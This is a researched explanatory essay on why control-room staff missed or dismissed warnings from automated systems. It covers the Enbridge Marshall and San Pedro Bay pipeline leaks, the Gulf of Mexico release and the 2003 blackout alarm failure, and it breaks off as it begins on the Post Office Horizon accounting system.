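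The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes a system of this kind on the San Pedro Bay Pipeline off California. The software repeatedly scanned the meters, kept a running total of the imbalance, and raised an alarm when the total passed a short-term or long-term limit.

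Enbridge, a Canadian company, used a more elaborate method to detect leaks on the pipeline that ruptured at Marshall, Michigan. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), its software used a hydraulic model of the pipe, including its diameter, length, valves and elevations, to calculate the expected flow and pressure between sections and compare them with the actual readings. Each alarm was labeled 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours, and a shorter time meant a larger suspected leak.

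Starting a pump can produce the same meter readings as a leak. Suppose a pump begins to push 10 barrels a minute into a long pipe, and three minutes pass before oil flows out of the far end at the same rate. By then the meters have recorded 30 barrels in and none out. The difference then stays at 30 barrels unless the pipe is leaking, in which case it keeps growing, so an operator has to wait to find out whether there is a leak. Stopping a pump lowers the pressure, as a leak does. Software can correct for these effects, but the NTSB notes that startups and shutdowns could impair Enbridge's leak detection.

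A gap in the oil causes a longer-lasting imbalance. Where the pressure in a pipe drops low enough for the oil to vaporise, a pocket of vapour forms. Engineers call this column separation. When pumping resumes, the incoming oil fills the gap before it reaches the far end, so the imbalance grows as it would in a leak until the gap is full. Enbridge's model assumed a pipe full of liquid, and its results became unreliable when a gap appeared. But a rupture also leaves a gap because oil escapes, so signs of column separation do not rule out a rupture.

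### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Staff ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, where each shift had 22 operators, two shift leads and one analyst for the leak software. The day-shift operator was responsible for Line 6B and three other lines. He had 29 years' experience, though he was requalifying under a mentor after six months' leave. He could see a leak alarm but depended on the analyst to interpret it. He told the NTSB that he was not familiar with the leak software's displays and had not been trained to use the software.

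On 25 July 2010 the operator was carrying out a planned shutdown. At 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown, the pipe split just downstream of the Marshall pump station. The station shut down automatically, and by 6:03 p.m. the operator had received several pressure alarms and a 5-minute leak alarm, the category for the largest leaks. All of these alarms could be explained without a leak, because pressures can be erratic during a shutdown. The analyst concluded that column separation near Marshall had set off the leak alarm, and phoned the operator to tell him. Within minutes the alarm cleared, as these alarms do when the oil stops flowing, whether or not the pipe is intact. The operator and his mentor told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall. The pressure there stayed at zero for the ten hours that the line was out of use.

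The company's procedure listed signs of a possible leak and required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff if three or more were present. The operator had three of these signs: an active leak alarm, a sudden fall in pressure, and a station that had shut itself down as the pressure dropped. The pumps were already stopping, so the calls to the field mattered most, but nobody made them.

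Enbridge required a spoken handover between shifts but no written record. The night operator learned that he was to start the line at about 4 a.m., but not that alarms had sounded during the shutdown. One of the night's two shift leads had not heard about the leak alarm either. The operator therefore saw zero pressure at Marshall without knowing how suddenly it had fallen. He already expected a difficult start because another pump station was out of service for an inspection.

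He began pumping at 4:04 a.m., and the first leak alarm came at 4:12. The night analyst told him column separation had caused it. The analyst then realised that nobody had adjusted the software for the closed valves at the inspected station, so it was not using live pressures from there. This fault was a fair reason to doubt the alarm, but it did not explain why the pressure just downstream of Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch at 4:24. The pressure there had reached 486 before the accident.

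By then the operator had passed a time limit that Enbridge had adopted because of an earlier accident. In March 1991, another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. Staff in Edmonton blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then told its US regulator that operators would have to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. Its column-separation procedure contained the same limit. Such a rule is useful because operators can stop the pumps without first deciding whether the alarm is right.

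On 26 July 2010, staff got round the ten-minute limit by using a draft of a new column-separation procedure, which Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. The draft covered starting a line with a known gap in the oil. The operator would first estimate how long the gap would take to fill, and the ten minutes would begin only after that time had passed. Another operator had used the draft once, on a line that the company had drained on purpose. Nobody had established that Line 6B contained such a gap, but a shift lead estimated that it would take about 20 minutes to fill, and pumping continued.

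Staff could have used the estimate as a test. At the rate the operator reported, 396,000 gallons an hour, 20 minutes of pumping would fill a gap of 132,000 gallons. By about 5 a.m., after nearly an hour, the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons. If the reported rate had held throughout, roughly 300,000 gallons were missing, more than twice the volume of the supposed gap. Another company procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% between oil pumped and oil received as a confirmed leak. This difference was about 80%. The shift lead ordered a shutdown, which took place at 5:03, but nobody declared a leak.

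At 6:35 a.m. the other shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The supervisor said they could identify the alarms as a leak, or as column separation and try again. He treated these as alternatives, although a rupture could have caused the column separation. The shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable when column separation was present. The supervisor told them to try again.

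The analyst's flowchart directed him to say that the software was showing column separation and was unreliable, and that the decision to start the line was the operator's. It did not contain the word "false". There could still be a leak when an alarm was unreliable, but once an alarm was called false, the control room treated the question as settled, and the procedures allowed pumping to resume without further approval. The analyst later told the NTSB that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak, but his colleagues had taken his answer as that judgement.

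Several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the night operator told the operator at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." The Sarnia operator, who could watch the line on his own SCADA screen, expressed disbelief at the plan for a second start. He told investigators that he raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed it, and the Sarnia operator, busy with other problems, did not pursue it. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. The night operator said "Something about this feels wrong" just before his shift ended.

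The operator who took over from him looked back through the SCADA data and found the large pressure drop from the previous evening. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked the company's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager thought a computer or instrument fault was more likely. He said that nobody had phoned, and that people would notice the smell of a rupture. Residents had been reporting a smell to the local emergency services since 9:25 the previous evening, and firefighters had searched for a gas leak without finding one. The manager agreed to a third start. At 11:17 a.m., before it took place, a gas utility worker phoned the control centre to report oil in a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture within minutes.

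The pipeline spilled 843,444 gallons. The NTSB estimated that the two restarts accounted for 683,436 gallons, or 81%. By these figures, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons if the control room had left the line shut.

Column separation was a reasonable first guess. The night analyst said it accounted for three out of five of his calls in a typical shift, but that figure covered every line he monitored. Line 6B had produced only three such alarms before the accident, all since 2009 and none near Marshall. Column separation usually occurs where a pipe crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall is nearly flat. The figure for all his lines therefore made column separation seem more likely than the record near Marshall would have.

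### San Pedro Bay, California, 2021

The leak off Huntington Beach was much smaller and in some ways harder to recognise. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the San Pedro Bay Pipeline, which carried oil about 17 miles from the Elly platform to a pump station in Long Beach. Nobody told Beta Offshore, the company that ran the pipeline. Cracks grew slowly in the damaged pipe until it began to leak on 1 October.

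That afternoon, the platform's tank for separating water from oil had malfunctioned, and the mixture in the pipeline became about half water instead of the usual 0.5%. Staff repaired the tank at about 16:00. When the first leak alarm sounded at 16:10, the two operators on the platform assumed that the extra water had caused it. The microwave link with the shore had also been failing on and off all day. The day operator considered that as a possible cause too, and told the NTSB that "it happens to us all the time".

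| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | What staff did | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 17:10 | Ran one pump for an hour, then let the line settle | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | Looked for a leak on the platform | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | Called in the pipeline superintendent, who rebooted the leak software | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | Switched to another flow meter on restarting | 21:12 |
| 21:23 | 21:24 | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves | 21:44 |
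| 22:01 | 22:33 | Left the line shut for 42 minutes | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | About 02:20 | Compared flows by hand, then sent a boat to look for oil | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | Sent the boat again in daylight | Not restarted |

Each of the seven restarts led to an alarm within 10 to 17 minutes. A communications link that failed at random would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A real leak would, and so might an error that occurred whenever a pump started. Records of ordinary starts could have distinguished between the last two, because an error of that kind would have set off alarms on those starts too.

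Staff spent the evening searching in the wrong place. The screen gave the leak's position as "Mile 0", which meant the platform end of the pipe. The night operator asked a colleague to check the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the point where it entered the water. The colleague found no leak, which strengthened the belief that the alarm was false, although the search had shown only that the position was wrong.

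The software calculated the leak's position from two pressure meters, one at each end of the pipe. According to the company's spill plan, the estimate could be accurate to within 5% of the distance between the meters, or nearly a mile, if the leak took more than a fifth of the flow. For smaller leaks, the error grew exponentially. An operator who saw only "Mile 0" could not tell how accurate the estimate was. The software also displayed figures that rose as a leak became more likely. The operators had watched those figures climb during the first hour and had responded by stopping the pump to let the line settle.

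After the seventh alarm, the night operator and the superintendent did the calculation themselves. From about 00:20 to 02:20, in 30-minute steps, they subtracted the flow meter reading at one end from the reading at the other. The pump station was receiving 16 to 20 barrels an hour less than the platform was sending. Their check bypassed the leak software and the faulty communications link, though it was not fully independent because it relied on the company's own meters. The pump had also been running for more than an hour when the test began, and the effect of starting a pump on this pipeline lasted only a few minutes.

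They stopped the pump and sent out a boat. Its crew followed the pipeline in the dark between about 03:30 and 05:10, using a spotlight and flashlights and trying to smell oil. They reported finding nothing, and a minute later the night operator restarted the pump.

How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that, after comparing the flows, the staff had put the chance of a leak at 80%, and that a night search would find the oil half the time. The chance of a leak after an empty search would then be:

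(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67%

Even with these invented figures, a leak would have been twice as likely as no leak. At 08:09, in daylight, the boat's crew found an oil sheen a mile and a half long.

Other people had noticed oil before the third alarm. The crew of a vessel in the bay reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30, and a satellite image from 18:58 showed a possible slick less than three miles from the pipeline. At 01:57, government analysts reported the image to the National Response Center, the federal office that receives spill reports. The office did not pass either report to Beta, and no rule required it to.

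Beta's written procedure required staff, in bold red letters, to shut the pipeline down if they suspected a leak or the software indicated one. They were also supposed to isolate the pipeline by closing valves at three locations. Instead, they treated each stop as a pause in their search for a fault. The pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours after the first alarm, based on the sum of the intervals in the table. The pipeline leaked an estimated 588 barrels, or about 25,000 gallons, and the NTSB put the damage, including the clean-up, at $160 million.

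### The Gulf of Mexico, 2023

Unlike the staff at San Pedro Bay, who had an alarm but did not believe it, the controllers of the Main Pass Oil Gathering system had only the readings. The system's roughly 66 miles of pipe carried crude oil from producers off Louisiana. Third Coast Infrastructure owned the system, and its affiliate Panther Operating Company ran it. At about 7 p.m. on 15 November 2023, a fitting on an underwater section lost its seal after ground movement had shifted the pipe.

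According to a penalty notice from the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA, 2026), an operator noticed an imbalance between the oil entering and leaving the system at about 7:30 p.m. Panther did not shut the system down. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, a summary of the investigation it completed in 2025, attributes this to the operator's uncertainty about the accuracy of the SCADA data. For more than 11 hours, the data "indicated but did not alert the operator of a leak". The company added a leak alarm to the SCADA system only after the accident, whereas in the next section's case an alarm failed to sound because its software had stopped.

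PHMSA describes a release of about 27,000 barrels (1.1 million gallons) that lasted more than nine hours. If it lasted nine to 11 hours, the average loss was roughly 2,500 to 3,000 barrels an hour, more than a hundred times what the San Pedro Bay staff measured by hand. Meter error can easily explain a small imbalance, but with a loss this large, staff should have shut the pipeline down while they looked for the cause. Insurance Journal (2025) reports the NTSB's view that the spill could have been much smaller if the control room had acted faster.

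On 31 December 2025, PHMSA issued a notice proposing a civil penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther for alleged violations that included failures in leak detection and emergency response, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced. Offshore (2026) called it the largest civil penalty ever for an offshore oil pipeline leak. It is about as much as PHMSA normally imposes in a whole year ($8 million to $10 million). Offshore's headline described the penalty as "imposed", but the notice only proposed it, and S&P Global reported that Panther had 30 days to respond. The notice does not establish that Panther broke the rules.

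### Why operators doubt a correct alarm

An operator who has heard many false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Suppose a pipeline has one real leak in ten years and one false alarm a week. Its operators will hear about 520 false alarms and one true one in that time, so an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 99.8% of the time.

Yet dismissing every alarm may be a bad policy, because a missed leak costs much more than an unnecessary stop. If a prompt shutdown would save $80 million, half the cost of the San Pedro Bay spill, stopping the line for all 521 alarms would save money as long as each stop cost less than about $150,000. The figures will differ from line to line, but the calculation shows why a company might want a fixed rule, such as Enbridge's ten minutes, instead of leaving the choice to an operator who has learned from experience to expect false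 alarms.

The same arithmetic suggests why such a rule is hard to keep. Nearly every stop will turn out to have been unnecessary, so staff will look for exceptions. Enbridge's draft procedure made a sensible exception for a line that staff knew to be partly empty. On Line 6B, staff used the exception by assuming that the line was partly empty, when they needed to establish that first.

In guidance on leak-detection software quoted by the NTSB, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, warns that "an excessive number of alarms will detract from the system credibility". It advises companies to evaluate each alarm individually instead of assuming that it has the same cause as earlier ones. The staff at San Pedro Bay did investigate individual alarms, but after ruling out an innocent explanation by rebooting the software or changing the meter, they went back to pumping, even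 though each explanation they eliminated should have made a leak seem more likely.

In two of the cases, the operators rejected one output of a system while accepting another, so their rejection of an alarm does not rule out automation bias. At Marshall, the analyst discounted the leak alarm because the software was unreliable, yet accepted the same software's indication of column separation. At San Pedro Bay, the staff doubted that there was a leak but trusted the software about where to look for one.

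In both cases, the controllers trusted the output that was harder to calculate. Software can detect missing oil mainly by comparing what goes into the pipe with what comes out, but it needs further assumptions about the pipe and its contents to determine where or why the oil is missing. The Gulf operator instead doubted the readings themselves. Comparing the meters by hand, as was done at San Pedro Bay, could have tested whether SCADA was transmitting the readings correctly.

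At Marshall, it was easy to dismiss the alarm but hard to overturn the analyst's verdict on it. The Sarnia operator had seen the evidence and objected to the right people, but he had no authority to keep the line shut. Of the four conditions for oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe, he met the one on knowledge but not the one on power to change the decision.

### Training and the limits of the displays

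The investigators placed most weight on training and management. The NTSB listed inadequate training of control-room staff among the "pervasive organizational failures" that made the long release at Marshall possible. Its chairman described "a complete breakdown of safety at Enbridge", according to ISHN's *Oil industry responds to NTSB report on Michigan crude oil spill* (2012). Canada's National Energy Board reviewed the Edmonton control room and noted that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures. For San Pedro Bay, the NTSB concluded that insufficient training had contributed to the 14-hour delay. It also urged pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems, which are organised programmes for finding and correcting risks before they cause accidents.

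Good evidence supports this emphasis. At both Marshall and San Pedro Bay, each company had written rules that, if followed, would have kept the line shut whatever the staff believed about the alarm. Enbridge's morning operator found the pressure drop in data that the night shift could have examined before either restart. Training also had gaps. Enbridge's simulators did not reproduce alarms from the leak software. The company trained operators, analysts and shift leads separately, although they had to reach decisions together, and it did not regularly assess the technical skills of its analysts and shift leads. The San Pedro Bay operators had never trained on a simulator and had no formal training on their leak software.

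Even with better training, operators would still have had displays that did not distinguish a leak from harmless causes of the same readings. Enbridge's SCADA system used the same sound for every alarm, however urgent. Its leak alarm disappeared when the flow stopped, even though the pipe was broken. Under one procedure for starting a line, staff were to suspect column separation if the line had not held its pressure while shut. But a ruptured line cannot hold pressure either, so the procedure would have pointed staff towards the wrong explanation when a line had ruptured.

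Enbridge's history also shows the limits of relying on rules and training. After Grand Rapids, it adopted a time limit to prevent this mistake, but 19 years later its staff made the same mistake with the limit still in force. Staff at two other companies also kept pumping despite signs of a leak, so poor training at one company cannot be the whole explanation. The reports do not show how much each factor contributed. The NTSB investigates accidents, so these accounts leave out the times when operators correctly stopped a line, or restarted one after a false alarm.

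The NTSB partly blamed the equipment in its later investigations. Its statement of probable cause for San Pedro Bay includes the incorrect leak location and the frequent communication-loss alarms. In the Gulf case, the NTSB concluded that leak-detection tools reduce uncertainty for operators who face abnormal data. Third Coast has reported that it is installing leak-detection software and has added the topic to its procedures and training. It set the tolerance of its new SCADA leak alarm from historical flow patterns. Too narrow a tolerance will produce the kind of false alarms that made the San Pedro Bay staff sceptical, while too wide a tolerance will miss small leaks.

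At Marshall and San Pedro Bay, the question was not settled until somebody saw oil. Direct evidence can lead to a much faster shutdown when it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In April 2025, an employee at a site on the Keystone pipeline in North Dakota heard a "mechanical bang" and shut the line down within two minutes, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Preliminary findings show a fatigue crack caused a Keystone Pipeline oil spill*. The employee did not have to decide whether a meter was faulty or a model was reliable. Even so, an estimated 3,500 barrels escaped, about six times as much as at San Pedro Bay. Most of a long pipeline also has no employee within earshot.

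## The alarm failure behind the 2003 North American blackout

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in a control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without alerting the operators. Over the next two hours, FirstEnergy lost the main power lines into the Cleveland and Akron area. The failure then spread to an area of about 50 million people across eight American states and Ontario. Unlike the pipeline controllers at Marshall and San Pedro Bay, who doubted the alarms they heard, FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission when they heard no alarms and assumed that all was well.

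The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from interviews, computer records and recorded telephone calls.

### What a grid control room's computers do

Operators run a power grid through an energy management system. Its SCADA equipment collects voltages, power flows, switch positions (open or closed) and other readings from power plants and substations every few seconds or minutes. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so the system sounds an alarm when a switch changes position or a reading passes a set limit.

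Meters do not cover the whole grid, and their readings never agree exactly. A state estimator is software that combines these readings with a model of how the lines connect, and calculates the voltages and flows across the whole grid that best fit them.

In an invented example, one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts (MW) coming in, and 58 MW and 45 MW going out. These readings cannot all be right, because the power going out should equal the power coming in. If the three meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 101 MW in, and 57 MW and 44 MW out, which changes each reading by 1 MW. If the meter that read 45 MW were missing, the software could still estimate that flow as 100 − 58 = 42 MW.

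The method depends on knowing which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines share a flow of 100 MW, and one of them disconnects. The other now carries the full flow, so a meter on that line and a meter on the total both read 100 MW. A model that still includes both lines assigns each one half of the total. Its closest fit is a total of 120 MW, with 60 MW on each line, which differs from the total meter by 20 MW and from the line meter by 40 MW. An engineer who sees a mismatch this large knows that something in the model or the data is wrong, but not necessarily what.

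Once the estimator has a good solution, a second program, called contingency analysis, tests what would happen if the grid lost one more line or power plant. It can warn of an overload before any reading passes an alarm limit.

### The afternoon of 14 August

Four other parties appear in the timeline. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, owned part of one of the failing lines. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, responsible for monitoring the grids of many companies, and PJM did the same job for AEP. The Perry nuclear plant was on FirstEnergy's grid. All the lines named are 345-kilovolt, the largest in the area. A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it.

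| Time | Computers and power lines | In and around FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Operators receive no notice |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32; operators say they have seen nothing at their end |
| 14:41 | Server running the alarm software fails; a backup takes over | Computer support staff receive an automatic page |
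| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Support staff receive another page; operators' screens slow down |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips and stays off | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Main server restarts with the alarm software still frozen | Support staff do not ask operators whether alarms are working |
| 15:19 | | AEP says its equipment confirms the 14:27 trip; an operator replies that without alarms he sees no problem |
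| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips and stays off | From 15:35, power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre report disturbances |
| 15:36 | | MISO phones about an overload that would follow the loss of Hanna–Juniper, unaware that the line has already gone |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time | At 15:42, an operator tells support staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | AEP phones again, and operators recognise that Star–South Canton is off |
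| 15:56 | More of the smaller lines have failed | PJM warns that the Sammis–Star line is overloaded; operators cannot confirm it |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star trips | The failure begins to spread beyond Ohio |

By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

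### Why silence looked like normal operation

An alarm system reports only exceptions, so a lack of alarms can mean either that the grid is healthy or that the alarm system has failed. FirstEnergy's system had no separate signal to warn operators that its alarms had failed. It kept collecting accurate data, and operators could have searched the screens one by one for changes. But this was slow, and they had no reason to start while they thought the alarms were working.

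A long gap between alarms can be a sign that the alarm system has failed. If a control room normally receives six alarms an hour at random times, the chance of receiving none is about 5% for half an hour and 0.25% for a full hour. FirstEnergy's operators received none for 88 minutes before one of them reported the fault. Real alarms come in bursts, so a long gap is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be if they came at random. Software can check for a fault directly by generating a test alarm every minute and warning the operator if it does not arrive.

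Other displays were also misleading. While both servers were down, the pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and no record shows that any operator noticed. The screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took as long as 59 seconds. The control room also had no map board, a wall diagram of the main lines and plants that many other control rooms used.

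One operator may have known earlier. His handwritten log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it afterwards and used the time of the last alarm. The operator at the other desk first logged the failure at 15:45. Alarms had failed before, and one member of staff told investigators that this failure did not surprise him. The company still had no routine for checking them.

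### What the support staff knew

FirstEnergy's computer support staff had known about the server failures for almost an hour when the operator called them. The system had paged them automatically when remote terminals failed at about 14:20, and again when each server went down. The Task Force says the staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. It found no sign that they told the control room, either when they began repairs or when they finished.

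After the restart at 15:08, the support staff checked that the computer and all the expected programs were running. They were, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. But this check could not show whether the alarm program was processing alarms or running without producing any. The staff could have found out by asking an operator whether he had received an alarm since the restart. FirstEnergy maintains that its support staff did not know the alarms were still not working until 15:42.

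By then, shutting down and restarting the whole system had become risky. Support staff discussed it, but the operators decided against it because they feared losing what remained of their view of the grid for an unknown length of time. A full restart early the next morning restored the alarms.

### The telephone calls as an independent check

AEP's first call gave FirstEnergy a good chance to discover that its alarms had failed. The two companies owned opposite ends of the Star–South Canton line, so AEP's equipment had detected the trip without using any of FirstEnergy's computers. If AEP was right, FirstEnergy should have received an alarm, and its operators could have investigated why it hadn't. They discussed the discrepancy at 14:51 but did not pursue it because they could find no evidence of the trip in their own control room.

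FirstEnergy's operators were checking an independent report against their alarm system, whose failure the report could have exposed. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, FirstEnergy's operator said he saw no problem because he had received no alarms. A minute later, AEP treated some of its own correct readings as a "fluke" and looked for a fault in its equipment.

From 15:35, the calls came from more places. A power plant reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened near the Perry plant. Perry's operator said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to agree that something was wrong, but suspected that the trouble was in the local distribution network or was "somebody else's problem". As late as 15:56, after PJM had warned them about Sammis–Star, one operator concluded that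 "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

None of these reports described the whole failure, and outside reports could be wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree and reported it at 15:45, but named a nearby line instead. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report added to the confusion. But together, the calls pointed to trouble on FirstEnergy's grid.

Nobody put the clues together in time. The Task Force found that operators rarely passed critical ones on to each other. The operator responsible for voltages worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. FirstEnergy had no systematic briefing for staff coming on shift, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies.

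### Why the regional coordinator could not catch the error

MISO was well placed to notice what FirstEnergy had missed, because its computers did not depend on the broken alarm software and were still receiving accurate readings from FirstEnergy's system. MISO's state estimator would not have been a fully independent check, since it used FirstEnergy's meters, but those meters were working.

At about 12:15, the estimator had produced a large mismatch. An analyst traced this to another company's line, which was out of service although the model still showed it as working. To investigate, he turned off the setting that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00, but he forgot to turn the setting back on and went to lunch.

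A colleague noticed at about 14:40. By then a tree had put another line out of service, the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, and the estimator again failed to find a solution because MISO's model still included that line. Losing the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy.

At 15:08, the support engineer at MISO removed the Stuart–Atlanta line from the model and got a valid solution. He then went to the control room and told the operators that he thought the line was out. Their outage schedule listed it as in service, so they told him to put it back in the model. The mismatch returned. MISO learned that the line had tripped at 14:02 only when it telephoned PJM at about 15:30, more than 20 minutes after the engineer had found the problem. The company that ran the line had not promptly posted the outage in the database that grid companies shared.

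FirstEnergy lost its Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05. From then on, losing Hanna–Juniper too would overload another line, and a working contingency analysis at MISO could have helped. Hanna–Juniper tripped at 15:32. MISO's analysis did not work again until 15:41, just as FirstEnergy was losing its third line.

MISO also received signals that the switches on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but its screens showed these as changes to individual switches, and operators had to look up which line they belonged to. MISO staff discovered the loss of the line that evening, when they went through the log. FirstEnergy had its own state estimator and contingency analysis program, but the automatic version of the analysis had been troublesome since 1995, and staff ran the analysis only when they had a question about the grid. They did not run it that afternoon because they were unaware of a problem.

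### The software fault

The alarm software was part of XA/21, a product made by General Electric (GE). The Register (2004) reported that engineers took about eight weeks after the blackout to find the fault. It was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes act in an unlucky order. A coding mistake let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted it.

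For example, two processes may share a list. One finds that line 8 is the next free line, but before it writes there, the other finds the same. Both write to line 8, and the result may be a mixture of the two entries. If either had acted a moment later, the list would have been fine. In XA/21, the error could occur only within a few milliseconds, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Engineers had to add delays to the program while feeding it alarms to reproduce the error in a laboratory.

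FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the alarm process stalled on one event and never finished it. New data piled up behind that event until it overflowed its storage space. When the main server failed, the system moved its programs to the backup as they were, including the stalled alarm process, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A second server protects against broken hardware, but this fault was in the software moved to the backup.

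### How far the software was to blame

GE Energy (2004) objected to suggestions that its software had caused the blackout, and said operators "had access to the accurate information the system was designed to deliver". This is partly right, because the data were accurate. But the operators did not know they needed to look for this information, and their screens were very slow for part of the afternoon. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked knowledge of the state of the system they were supposed to oversee.

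The Task Force did not treat the coding error as a sufficient cause either. It identified four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy had not studied its grid well enough to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to falling voltage.
- Its operators did not recognise that conditions were deteriorating.
- It had let trees grow too tall under its lines.
- The regional coordinators did not give effective help.

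Under the second heading, the Task Force blamed FirstEnergy for lacking procedures to keep operators informed about their tools, to test those tools after repairs, and to handle communication between support staff and operators. It also criticised the lack of backup monitoring tools.

The first three lines failed because each touched a tree that should not have been there. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its emergency limit when it tripped, Hanna–Juniper 88% and Star–South Canton 93%. Working alarms would not have kept these lines in service, but operators would have known about the first permanent loss an hour before Sammis–Star tripped.

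It is less certain what the operators could have done with that hour. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load at 15:00, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before Sammis–Star tripped. The company had no automatic scheme for this and could disconnect few customers remotely. The Task Force also says that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. Better information would therefore have helped only if operators had been prepared to black out part of their own area and able to do it quickly.

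### Rules on monitoring tools and notice of their failure

FirstEnergy had decided to replace XA/21 well before the blackout and was not running the latest version. A February 2004 order, quoted in ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004), required the company to replace the system and, in the meantime, to install all fixes needed for reliable operation. According to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, FirstEnergy said it had applied GE's fixes and moved up the replacement.

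The Task Force recommended better real-time tools and more emergency training across the industry. It also asked companies to monitor the health of their control-room computers and set up procedures for support staff to tell operators about any computer problem that might affect their view of the grid. Some companies had treated their energy management systems as "black box" technologies and left them out of their risk assessments.

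The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), as it is now called, wrote the industry's reliability standards but had no detailed requirements for testing these systems and no power to enforce its rules. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

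Since 2018, NERC's standard TOP-010-1(i) has specifically required companies that run transmission grids to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. A companion standard, IRO-018-1(i), applies the same rule to regional coordinators. These rules address the problem at FirstEnergy, where operators did not know that their alarms had stopped working, provided that the monitor does not stall along with the alarm software.

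Control rooms still have trouble with these tools. NERC's *SOR 2025 Technical Assessment* devotes a section to loss of situational awareness. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new industry guidance about a "SCADA Failover Event". A failover is a transfer from one server to another, the step at which FirstEnergy's backup inherited the stalled program. One event does not show how often such problems occur, and even a full count of reported failures would leave out those that nobody noticed. FirstEnergy's alarm failure might have been among these if the company's lines had not touched any trees that afternoon.

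## The Post Office Horizon accounts that branch staff could not check

A British subpostmaster who could not explain a shortfall in the branch accounts usually had to pay it. Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. From late 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, an integrated data system from the computer firm ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who did not know that their software had failed, many subpostmasters were sure that Horizon was wrong but could not prove it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015.

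In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in Bates v Post Office, a High Court case brought by 555 people. Lawyers call this ruling the Horizon Issues judgment.

### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Before Horizon, subpostmasters accounted to the Post Office on paper, though some also used software. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, traces the system to an abandoned project for paying welfare benefits by card. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day across many thousands of branches, but nearly all its calculations were simple arithmetic.

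Staff entered each transaction at the counter. Over time these came to include bank withdrawals, lottery tickets, vehicle licences and utility bills, as Communications of the ACM describes. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. Horizon then compared the count with its own figure:

shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash counted in the branch

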